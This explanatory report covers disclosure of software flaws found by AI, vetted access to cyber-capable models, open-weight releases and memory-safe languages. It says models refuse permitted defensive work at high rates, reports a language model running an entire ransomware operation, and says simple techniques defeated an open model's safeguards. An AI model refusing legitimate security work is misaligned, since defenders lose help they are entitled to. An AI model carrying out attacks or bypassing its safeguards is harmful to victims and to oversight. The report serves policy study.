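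Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* leaves more room for judgement by letting the company adjust a deadline when a fix is unusually complex. It also commits the company to agreeing on a pace with maintainers before sending them many reports. If a maintainer has not answered after 15 days, the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator. The new deadlines do not cover AI findings that no person has reviewed.

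This flexibility can make deadlines less credible. Anthropic acknowledged in November that it had not published some high- and critical-severity flaws even though its 90-day deadline had passed, and it gave those maintainers another 30 days. The extra time may have helped overloaded volunteers, but in Arora and colleagues' model, a deadline speeds up a patch only if the vendor expects it to be enforced.

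### Severity and the wait after a patch

Project Zero reports only flaws it considers substantially severe and treats them all alike. Silvanovich argues that severity determines how much a flaw can hurt users but doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it.

Rescorla's formula gives this argument some support. Its threshold for reporting is C_pub / (C_priv + C_pub), so doubling the damage a flaw does both before and after it becomes public leaves the threshold unchanged.

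When a maintainer doesn't have time to fix every flaw, the most severe should usually come first, and Anthropic's two deadlines encourage that order. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when the two disagree about severity, so rating a flaw "medium" instead of "high" usually gains the maintainer 15 days. This may tempt a vendor to rate its own flaws leniently.

The other main disagreement is how long to wait after a patch before publishing the details. Suppose the company patches the photo viewer on day 29. Project Zero would publish the next day under its 2028 rule, while Anthropic would normally wait until day 59. If the company never released a patch, Project Zero would still publish on day 30, and Anthropic would do the same for a severe flaw unless it granted an extension.

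Silvanovich sees no use in waiting to publish a flaw's details after it is patched. Attackers can now work out the flaw from the patch almost at once, she argues, so secrecy only gives users a false sense of safety. She concedes that assuming no delay between a patch and an exploit is imperfect. Even when given the patched program, the best agent in the CyberBinGym tests usually failed to complete an exploit. Anthropic's wait may therefore still hold back less capable attackers, with little harm to defenders who have already received the patch.

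Project Zero's "Full 90" rule rewards fast patching in a way that "90+30" does not. A company that releases its patch on day 20 can expect publication on day 50 under "90+30" and on day 90 under "Full 90". Under "Full 90", each day saved on the patch gives users another day to install it before the details appear.

### Whether flaws found by AI are already public

Even a 30-day deadline assumes that the flaw is private when the finder reports it. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued that this is no longer true for most flaws found with AI. He reasoned that if someone finds a bug with more or less standard AI tools, other people can find it the same way, so the bug is not secret. He also argued that a private mailing list exists only to handle secret bugs, and that secrecy makes any bug harder to fix because fewer people can help. *Documentation* (Tarreau, 2026), an email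 to the kernel's developers, quotes this argument and then answers it.

Later that month, Torvalds also complained that the private list made duplication worse because reporters could not see each other's reports, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. He said developers were spending their time forwarding messages and telling people that someone had fixed the bug weeks before.

By then the Linux kernel's developers had written in their documentation that anyone who used AI to identify a bug "must treat it as public". They gave the number of duplicate reports as their reason. The reporter should describe the bug openly but withhold the reproducer, mentioning only that it exists so that maintainers can ask for it. For private bugs, the developers still allowed an embargo, normally of up to seven days from the start of the release process, or 14 in exceptional cases. They would delay a fix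 only to allow for testing and large rollouts.

Not all of Torvalds's colleagues fully accepted his argument. Tarreau called it "only 99.9% true". A lot depends on luck and on how someone works with the tool, so a skilled person might occasionally find something that nobody else would. But most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional. In another reply, *Documentation*, Zijlstra (2026) suggested that a reproducer that only crashes the kernel could be public, but that anyone who had built a full exploit should report it privately. The final rule was stricter and kept even the reproducer off public lists.

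Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected that a flaw anyone could find is different from one that people know about. An AI model may make a flaw easier to find, but someone still has to look for it. After a public report, many people know about a flaw that perhaps only a handful had noticed.

The objection seems right about what "public" means. Three duplicate reports in two days show that a flaw is easy to find, but not that criminals have found it. The practical case for the rule is stronger than Torvalds's definition. If private handling delays a fix by three weeks and attackers have a good chance of finding the flaw in that time, users may be safer with an immediate public report and a fix the next day. The rule therefore works best for projects that can fix bugs quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* notes that Greg KH,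 another senior kernel developer, already worked this way, finding bugs with his own AI system and publishing each with a fix.

### Replies on the oss-security list

Maintainers of other software had begun a similar debate in April on oss-security, a public mailing list for open-source security. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, was tempted to give up embargoes on flaws found by AI. Stanley said his team embargoed flaws for at most 90 days but was struggling with the flood of reports, and that the strain was causing more accidental leaks. Many developers had also come to rely on public AI services and resisted being told not to use them on embargoed flaws. If the reports were public, volunteers from the wider community could help.

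Tarreau went further and wrote that "Embargoes now play against security", because users stay exposed during any delay. He had started removing unneeded details from the notes that accompany each fix and merging the fixes without waiting. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, pointed out that the maintainers of several programs that run the internet's address system, including BIND and Unbound, seemed to agree that secrecy was pointless.

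Stanley reported that some of his colleagues wanted to keep embargoes. One of their reasons was that AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that anyone could find the same flaw with the same model amounts to saying that anyone with enough time and money could find any flaw. This was a fair reply, but it is weaker as prices fall. At about $20 per bug, the figure measured in one 2026 test, cost would stop very few attackers, though someone may still need many runs to find a particular flaw.

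Another reason concerned the risk that AI services leak findings by training later models on them. Stanley's colleagues pointed out that some business contracts rule this out. In any case, new data took about six months to reach a public model, twice as long as Stanley's longest embargo. But in a May message to the kernel's own list, which Peisach quotes, Greg KH wrote that all modern language models feed their output into later training, and that this makes any finding public.

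Douglas Bagnall of Samba gave the most important argument for coordination. He wrote that if AI makes it easier to turn a patch into an exploit, it becomes more important for everyone to patch at the same time. Secrecy before the patch may be less useful than it was, but an uneven release is more harmful. He also suggested that projects may need different rules. Engineers at his company spend their working lives planning upgrades to OpenStack, a large cloud system, while their desktop computers update curl without anyone noticing.

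Yves-Alexis Perez wrote that Tarreau's quiet fixes hide important security changes from the people who package software for others. Packagers don't have time to read every change to every project, so they miss some of these fixes. An attacker with an AI model can check every change, and may find the flaws whose fixes packagers missed.

### Copy Fail

A disclosure that spring showed what can happen when packagers don't get a warning. Copy Fail was a flaw in the Linux kernel that let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it. This matters most on shared machines, but it also helps an intruder who has broken into a limited account. The security company Theori, which came third in the AI Cyber Challenge, announced the flaw under its Xint name.

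Most people get Linux through a distribution, such as Red Hat's or Debian's, rather than directly from the kernel's developers. A distribution's maintainers combine the kernel with other software and support older versions for years. When the kernel's developers fix a flaw, each distribution's maintainers must adapt the change to their own versions, test it and send it to users.

Red Hat says Copy Fail's finders told the kernel's developers in advance but not the distributions. The exploit became public before the distributions had patches ready, according to the podcast episode *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways*, in which Brian Pak and Andrew Wesie of Theori acknowledge that mistakes were made. For most users, the result was much the same as full disclosure.

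A reporter who tells the Linux kernel's developers about a flaw may wrongly assume that they will warn everyone else. According to the kernel's documentation, its security team concentrates on fixing bugs and leaves coordination with distributions to a separate private list called linux-distros. The team strongly recommends that reporters not contact that list until a maintainer has accepted a fix. An embargo on the kernel's list starts when a fix is available, whereas one on linux-distros starts with the first message, even if there is no fix yet.

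The usual definition of coordinated disclosure allows publication "after a fix", which could mean after the developers fix the code or after users receive the fix. In the case of Copy Fail, the kernel was fixed before its users received the fix. If the deadline starts when the finder tells the original developers, distributions may have only a few days left before publication, or none.

Telling more people would have reduced this risk but made a leak more likely. Within days, someone leaked the details of a second kernel flaw, Dirty Frag. Red Hat reports that the leak forced the flaw's finder, Hyunwoo Kim, to publish before anyone could develop patches. If each of 50 organisations in an embargo has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent.

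### The PHP leak and OpenAI's plan

That problem returned on a much larger scale in October 2026, with two flaws in PHP, the programming language that most websites use. Either flaw could let an attacker without an account run commands on a web server.

PHP's developers had seen the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). They considered several fixes, but each would have caused other problems, such as breaking existing programs. The security team worked by consensus, could not agree, and knew of no way to exploit the flaw, so the work kept stalling. On 11 August 2026, the security company Calif reported a way to exploit it, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The foundation's security staff then made the fix their top priority and eventually worked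 through weekends.

They kept the flaws private for most of the next ten weeks while distributors prepared. Two days before the planned release, the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif had also mistakenly published a video of its proof of concept at work. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread and helped others who were trying to write exploits. The PHP developers brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October.

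Hours before that release, Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance, gave it to its own customers. The PHP Foundation complained that attackers could study the fix while every other user was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of exploits justified the decision, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports aren't credible. The PHP Foundation had looked at several supposed exploits on the evening before the release and found none that worked. However, InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches. If so, someone knew of the flaws before the public leak, which would have been a stronger reason to release the patch early to everyone than for one company to release it alone.

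The PHP case is also a test of the new deadlines, because the repair took 71 days from Calif's report. Under a 60-day rule without exceptions, the details would have become public on 10 October, 11 days before the patch. Under a 30-day rule, they would have come out on 10 September. The developers were already working as fast as they could, so a shorter deadline would probably not have sped up the repair much after August. In 2024, it might have helped a great deal by forcing them to choose one of the imperfect fixes.

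OpenAI, which helped to coordinate the response, used it as the basis for a general plan. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes the work on PHP, and Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out the five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and develop a fix. They use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws.
2. Affected organisations get an early warning. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for example, while a distributor adapts the fix to an older version.
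3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the fix and the date are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

Organisations qualify for early warning based on their role in protecting others, how much time they need to act and whether they can keep a secret. The maintainers make the final decision. Each participant receives only the information its job requires, which may be a few signs of attack or a working proof of concept. If the flaw leaks or attackers start using it, the group reconsiders the disclosure date.

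This plan would have given the distributions early warning of Copy Fail. It would not have stopped Chainguard, which presumably met all three criteria, and it includes no penalty for breaking an embargo. OpenAI published its first policy on reporting flaws in other people's software in June 2025, in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. In October 2026 it was still asking maintainers and researchers how long disclosure windows should be and how to weigh wide early warning against the risk of a leak.

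Distributors have reason to want time and trust as well as speed. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, written for Red Hat after the PHP leak, Fox (2026) argues that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process run by people who trust each other. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) describes the main challenge as giving maintainers, distributors and operators clear information and enough time to protect their users. Distributors have to deal with the consequences when a finder publishes early, so they naturally ask for more time than finders want to give.

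### Duties to report to governments

In the PHP case, OpenAI and its partners chose to involve governments. In the European Union and China, the law requires some reports.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of products with software in them. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to send an early warning to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available. They do not have to report a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, so Marta's report would not by itself oblige the photo viewer's company to tell anyone.

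The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires reports of exploited flaws and serious incidents, mostly from manufacturers, and imposes lighter duties on organisations that support open-source software. In the oss-security debate, Greg KH overstated the requirement when he told Perez that all projects would have to report their security fixes to the EU from the end of 2027, so that distributions could follow a single feed. Distributions will still have to find most security fixes themselves.

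Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require a company to report a flaw in its network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The rules also restrict publication before a patch is available, and forbid people to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Later in 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program, to the program's maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry too.

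Critics worry that such reports will help attackers. In an open letter of October 2023, more than 50 security specialists warned EU lawmakers that a collection of unpatched flaws would tempt thieves, and that governments might use the reports for spying. They asked lawmakers to ban such use and to require reports only after a patch was available. The final act kept the 24-hour limit, but it allows a national team to delay passing a report to other countries when the flaw is especially sensitive. Early reports also need to include only general information about the flaw.

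The danger is greater in China, where a report can reach the state before anyone else has found the flaw. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, traced how the ministry shares reports with other bodies, including some connected to China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that Chinese groups' increased use of zero-days probably reflected the first full year of the rules. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but it does not show that any particular attack began with a company's report, and those groups were also finding flaws themselves.

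An agency that receives a report of a flaw can keep the flaw for its own use or help get it fixed, just as it could if it had found the flaw itself. Here the vendor already knows about the flaw, so the agency can use it only until users install the patch. A shorter deadline reduces that time, as long as the vendor can meet it.

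## Limiting who can use AI bug-finders

Suppose Marta and Joel both upload the photo viewer's code to the same AI service and ask it to find a memory error and show what triggers it. Their requests are identical. If the provider (the company that runs the service) answers both, Joel gets a finding to sell, but if it refuses both, Marta has nothing to report. To treat them differently, the provider has to look at who is asking or whose code it is. It can also give both of them the finding but refuse to write an exploit. Anthropic has tried all of these.

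### Checking the user

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but let only selected organisations use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The roughly 50 initial partners build or run software that many others depend on. Anthropic explained in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. After a month the partners had found, though not necessarily patched, more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

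A provider can pick 50 well-known companies by hand, but many thousands of other people do security work. For them Anthropic runs a scheme that relaxes its models' restrictions for users it has vetted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers it has had since October 2026, all of which include recent Mythos models:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
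|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Confirming and ranking flaws, malware analysis, responding to break-ins | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

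An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as credit for a recent CVE, and must confirm that it runs background checks on staff. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed its Red Team responses. It normally keeps users' data to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time.

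OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August 2026. Daybreak Blue removes a layer of filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained to find zero-days, build exploits and refuse fewer requests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), individuals can apply for either tier. Independent researchers can therefore ask OpenAI for help with exploits that Anthropic offers only to organisations.

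OpenAI's researchers have used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's V8 that an attacker could have combined, and more than 400 flaws in an operating system kernel. The technology chief of SpecterOps, a security company with early access, says the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved in weeks. These results show what the model can do, but they give little evidence of how well the vetting works, which is hard to measure because an impostor who passes looks like every other approved user.

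Joel might well pass the vetting, since he could be a bug bounty hunter with a passport and a record of honest reports. The provider would learn who he is and what he has done before, but not what he will do next. The identity check does make him easier to trace, which should be a stronger deterrent to someone who fears prosecution than to a spy agency that can set up a company to pass the check.

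Attackers also have reason to steal honest users' accounts. Anthropic therefore requires Defense Access organisations to replace their API keys at least every seven days. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a physical security key.

### Checking the target

A provider could instead check who owns the code. Having a copy of a company's private code is fairly good evidence of ownership, although Google's analysts suspect that spies have stolen source code to search it for flaws. This check doesn't work for open-source code, which anyone can download.

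OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched on 8 October 2026, avoids the problem by controlling who receives the findings. A project's core maintainers sign up, and Anthropic scans the code from time to time for free and sends the reports only to them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* limits the service to established projects that matter to many users' security. It usually excludes forks (separately developed copies of a project), which also makes it harder for a stranger to copy a library and pose as its maintainer.

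Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human review as the bottleneck in the company's other scans. Projects that join OSS Scanner agree to receive reports that no human has reviewed.

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, arranged something similar for itself as a Glasswing participant. Its staff ran Claude Mythos 5 on 230 of its code repositories over three days in August 2026. Before the scans, 75 of its project committees wrote descriptions of what their software should protect against and what it deliberately trusts. Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that scans with such a description cost about a fifth less, because the model did less work rediscovering deliberate design decisions. Sensitive findings went to each project's private list with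 a drafted patch.

Checking the target separates maintainers from strangers much better than an identity check does. But Marta is a stranger too, since she doesn't work for the photo viewer's company, and neither do most of the 19,000 researchers who contribute to Trend Micro's programme. A provider that sent findings only to the owners of the code would shut them out along with Joel. It would also need each owner to agree to a scan, and a company that ignores reports of flaws may not.

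### Limiting the output

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting a user direct the model freely. Someone who can receive only a patch or a security alert has much less chance to steer the model towards an attack. Since August, business customers have been able to run Mythos 5 through Claude Security without using the model directly. They choose code they own and get back a list of its flaws, with the type, severity and a suggested fix for each. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build the model into their products in the same way.

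A more common version of this policy lets users find and fix flaws but not get finished exploits. Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's verification scheme, says Anthropic refuses to help anyone with things like ransomware. It says Anthropic also blocks exploitation and other work with clear defensive uses, but that vetted users can have this block lifted.

This policy fits the weak claim, that attackers and defenders do the same work to find a flaw and then do different things with it. It gives Marta and Joel the same finding but leaves Joel to write the exploit himself. That could be a real obstacle, since even the best agent in the CyberBinGym tests triggered many more flaws than it could exploit. It would hinder an experienced exploit developer less, since they may need only the finding.

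OpenAI has measured where its own line falls. It gave its models a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Vetting for Daybreak Blue therefore makes almost no difference to requests of this kind. Defenders on that tier still get a strong bug-finder. In an OpenAI test of finding flaws and reporting them well, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.6-Cyber, which sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better when the task was to find new flaws and demonstrate the greatest possible damage.

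But maintainers need proof, and a provider that refuses too much would leave them with the unproven reports they already complain about. A file that crashes the photo viewer is enough proof, but logic errors are harder to prove without an exploit. For the BountyBench flaw that let one customer delete another's project, the request that proved the flaw was also the exploit, so no rule about outputs could allow the proof and refuse the exploit.

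The PHP case shows another drawback of withholding help with exploits. The developers made the repair their top priority only after Calif reported a way to exploit the flaw, so an AI service that would show the crash but not help exploit it might have left the flaw unfixed for longer. Under the present rules, a company like Calif could probably qualify for help with exploits, but the provider would still have to check the user.

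### Researchers and projects left out

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic warns that its filters may block permitted work even for vetted users. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access. OSS Scanner is usually closed to new projects, and Anthropic intends it for those that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it least suits volunteers with a backlog of unread reports.

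The Chinese company Z.ai cites this as a reason to release its models openly. According to Baptista and Chen, it argues that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, instead of depending on a few companies that keep their models closed.

Governments can also cut off access that a provider wants to offer. According to the Atlantic Council, the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which led Anthropic to disable customers' access. Fable 5 was the general-use version of Mythos, with dual-use security work blocked.

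Access has widened a good deal since April, when it was limited to about 50 partners. People without it also have alternatives. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that the security company AISLE claimed its own agents did better in several tests. Exclusion therefore harms honest researchers less, but attackers can use the same alternatives, which makes the restrictions less useful.

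### What the law protects

New laws may give providers another reason to refuse. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examines ten bills in seven US states. Four are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills require large AI developers to plan for catastrophic risks, which in most of the bills include cyberattacks. None regulates security researchers, and none has a safe harbour (a rule that protects people who meet certain conditions) for authorised research that uses a leading model.

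State bills and laws differ on whether an authorised security test could count as an attack. A Michigan bill covers attacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and does not mention whether the computer's owner gave permission. California's law concerns cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which excludes a test that a person directs but could include an authorised test that an agent runs by itself. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, which excludes a test that the owner has approved.

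Ordinary research falls far below the scale of harm these measures address. Michigan's bill concerns more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and California's law sets the threshold for deaths or serious injuries at more than 50. Disclose.io worries about how developers will comply. A company that must document how it limits the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse an ambiguous request, and most of the bills give it no reason to ask first whether the requester is authorised. Disclose.io presents this as an inference, and AI companies were already refusing such requests before the bills were drafted. Even Connecticut's definition would not oblige a provider to serve an authorised tester.

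### Models that anyone can download

None of these checks works on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developer can't see what people do with their copies or take them back.

Z.ai announced such a model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released the weights under a licence that lets people use and modify them freely. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for those of their models that are best at exploiting flaws.

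Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). GLM-5.3 built 50 in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. These researchers work for Anthropic, whose policy of restricted access is easier to justify if an open rival is dangerous, but they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders.

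Government testers have measured how far open models trail closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short security tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. The best open model at the time was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On the short tasks it matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap for most of 2025 at six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, got a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model's security abilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

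AISI cautioned that its result did not predict how soon an open model would match the much larger jump Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to matching that jump on Anthropic's exploit test, and its weights were available four to five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that a few criminals running a model privately could manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in, with no provider watching. On this view, a restricted model matters less to attackers than a slightly weaker one that they control.

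### Who should get a new model first

Providers reply that restrictions only have to hold for a while. If defenders get a model several months before attackers have anything as good, they can patch the vulnerabilities it finds. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) modeled this reasoning as a mathematical game in *The Oracle's Gambit*.

The AI company moves first, by releasing a new model to everyone at once, withholding it from everyone, or giving it to the defender some number of weeks before the attacker. The defender and attacker then race to patch or exploit the same flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it is out. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better model makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

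If a step succeeds with probability p each week, it takes 1/p weeks on average. For the new model, Mythos Preview, the paper puts the weekly chance of finding a flaw at 0.31 and of writing an exploit at 0.26. An attacker who uses it therefore needs an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The same calculation for each side, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the older model, gives:

| Who has the new model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
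|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Releasing the AI bug-finder to both sides speeds up both, but the attacker's lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three. If only the defender has it, the patch comes out about a week and a half before the exploit. These averages leave out attacks that start from the patch, but the full model includes them.

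In the full model, giving both sides ever better AI made attacks more frequent but barely changed the defender's losses. Keeping the attacker one AI model behind reduced those losses by more than a quarter. For Mythos Preview, the best head start for the defender was 24 weeks when the two sides competed over two flaws, and typically 12 weeks when there was only one.

The evidence for giving defenders early access is much stronger than the evidence for a head start of 168 days. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates, early access remained the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of trials for each new model. But the weekly probabilities are guesses by another AI model, GPT-5.1, which role-played five security experts and worked from benchmark results. The best length for the head start also depends on how much delay costs the AI company, and the researchers had no data on that. The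 game includes only one AI company, so no rival can end the head start early, and it leaves out attackers who pose as defenders.

### How defenders used the head start

Anthropic's partners had between 17 and 22 weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out, slightly less than the model's recommended lead time. Some used the time well, including Mozilla, which had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox by May. Others started late. Apache's scans took place the month GLM-5.3 was released, so its volunteers had a few weeks at most to fix the flaws Mythos 5 found before attackers could download a comparable model.

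Open-source projects in general were further behind. By 2 November, more than two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Patching those flaws may not have protected users from attackers with GLM-5.3, which had few findings in common with Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Echo's test. Such attackers might find many flaws that Anthropic's partners had missed.

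The feared wave of attacks was not yet visible by early October. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of known attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But the weights had been public for little more than a month, and investigators can seldom tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

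In Landolt and colleagues' game, the speed of writing and testing patches affected the outcome more than the speed of finding flaws. Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund, announced in August, aims partly to speed up patching by offering $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. The credits pay for a model's work, but maintainers still have to find time to read the patches.

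## Whether defence needs an attacker's knowledge

Programmes such as Glasswing are based on the assumption that defenders protect software by finding its flaws before attackers do. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that defenders should train AI to carry out attacks. But programmers can also rule out a whole class of flaws without finding any, which takes much less of an attacker's knowledge.

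### The argument for teaching AI agents to hack

Zhuo and colleagues published their argument in February 2026. It has four premises:

- AI agents make attacks on ordinary targets profitable, so such attacks are bound to come.
- The safeguards that developers put on AI models will not stop attackers.
- Defenders have to predict how attackers will exploit their systems, and only AI agents that can attack will do this at the necessary scale.
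- Developers can confine these agents and release only what defenders need.

Murphy and Stone also expect AI to make ordinary targets worth attacking. Zhuo and colleagues add that AI agents don't have to be reliable. If an attempt costs $5 and a success brings in $1,000, a 1 per cent success rate is profitable. One objection is that criminals need stealth and reliability, and may avoid tools that fail unpredictably. Zhuo and colleagues reply that early phishing kits were also unreliable but still made money. Later events support them. Happe and colleagues report the first documented case of a language model carrying out an entire ransomware operation, which took place in July 2026.

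The paper covers five kinds of safeguard, from filtering a model's training data to controlling who can use it. It argues that removing exploits from the training data does little, because a model that can reason about code can work out attacks it has never read about. Refusals and filters fail once attackers have the weights and can retrain the model or run it without the filters. GLM-5.3 fits this description, since simple techniques defeated its safeguards. But a safeguard that eventually fails can still be worth having, because it may give defenders the kind of head start that helped them in Landolt and colleagues' game.

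The claim that defenders must predict attacks is weaker. Its best support is the backlog of unpatched flaws. Attackers exploit few published vulnerabilities, so a maintainer with a hundred unread reports would like to know which ones matter, and an agent that tried to exploit them all could help rank them. But the maintainer can add the missing length check to the photo viewer without knowing whether attackers would exploit the flaw. An agent's failure to exploit a flaw is also poor evidence that the flaw is harmless, because next year's agent may succeed.

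Zhuo and colleagues propose containing the agents by testing each version and using the results to decide where it may run. The strongest would work only in cyber ranges, which are isolated replicas of real systems, with a tamper-evident log of every action. Developers would use the records of successful attacks to write patches and tests, and to train separate "defensive-only" agents for public release. These agents would only detect flaws, explain their causes and repair them.

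But attackers need flaws detected and explained too. Like other limits on a model's output, the separation might slow Joel down, but he would still get his finding.

Developers probably also don't have to teach these skills deliberately. Zhuo and colleagues listed obstacles such as scarce data on complex attacks, and described trained agents that discover zero-days as "underexplored". Two months later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which according to Happe and colleagues had no specific training for security work. Developers who want general models that are good at programming may get models that are capable attackers, even if they don't intend to.

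### Languages that prevent memory errors

A lot of older software is written in C and C++, which let a program write to any memory address it calculates. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents this. If the photo viewer's programmers had used Rust, its buffer would have carried its own length, and the program would have checked that length before writing. The programmer's mistake would still be a nuisance, because a 200-character caption would stop the viewer, but the caption would not overwrite anything, so the mistake would not be a vulnerability. Rust's compiler also rejects code that might use memory after releasing it.

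This protection works even if nobody finds the caption flaw or thinks about captions. However, programmers can bypass some of the rules in code they mark "unsafe", and a mistake there can still corrupt memory.

Android provides the best-known measurements. Google (2022) reported that about 21 per cent of the new low-level code in Android 13 was in Rust. Android contained about 1.5 million lines of Rust by then, and nobody had found a memory-safety vulnerability in them. According to The Hacker News (2025), such vulnerabilities in Android as a whole fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time.

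Google achieved this mainly by changing how it wrote new code, without replacing all the old. That can work because new code tends to have more undiscovered flaws than code that has had years of repairs. The change does not seem to have slowed Google's development. Its Rust changes had to be withdrawn a quarter as often as its C and C++ changes, and took 25 per cent less time to review.

Vander Stoep also reports that memory-safety flaws are a thousand times less dense in Rust than in Android's C and C++. A commenter in an online discussion of *Rust in Android* points out that this estimate rests on a single flaw in Rust code and that nobody ran a controlled experiment. Finding a second flaw would have halved the ratio. Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. The fall in the yearly totals is stronger evidence, though the totals depend on how hard people look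 for flaws.

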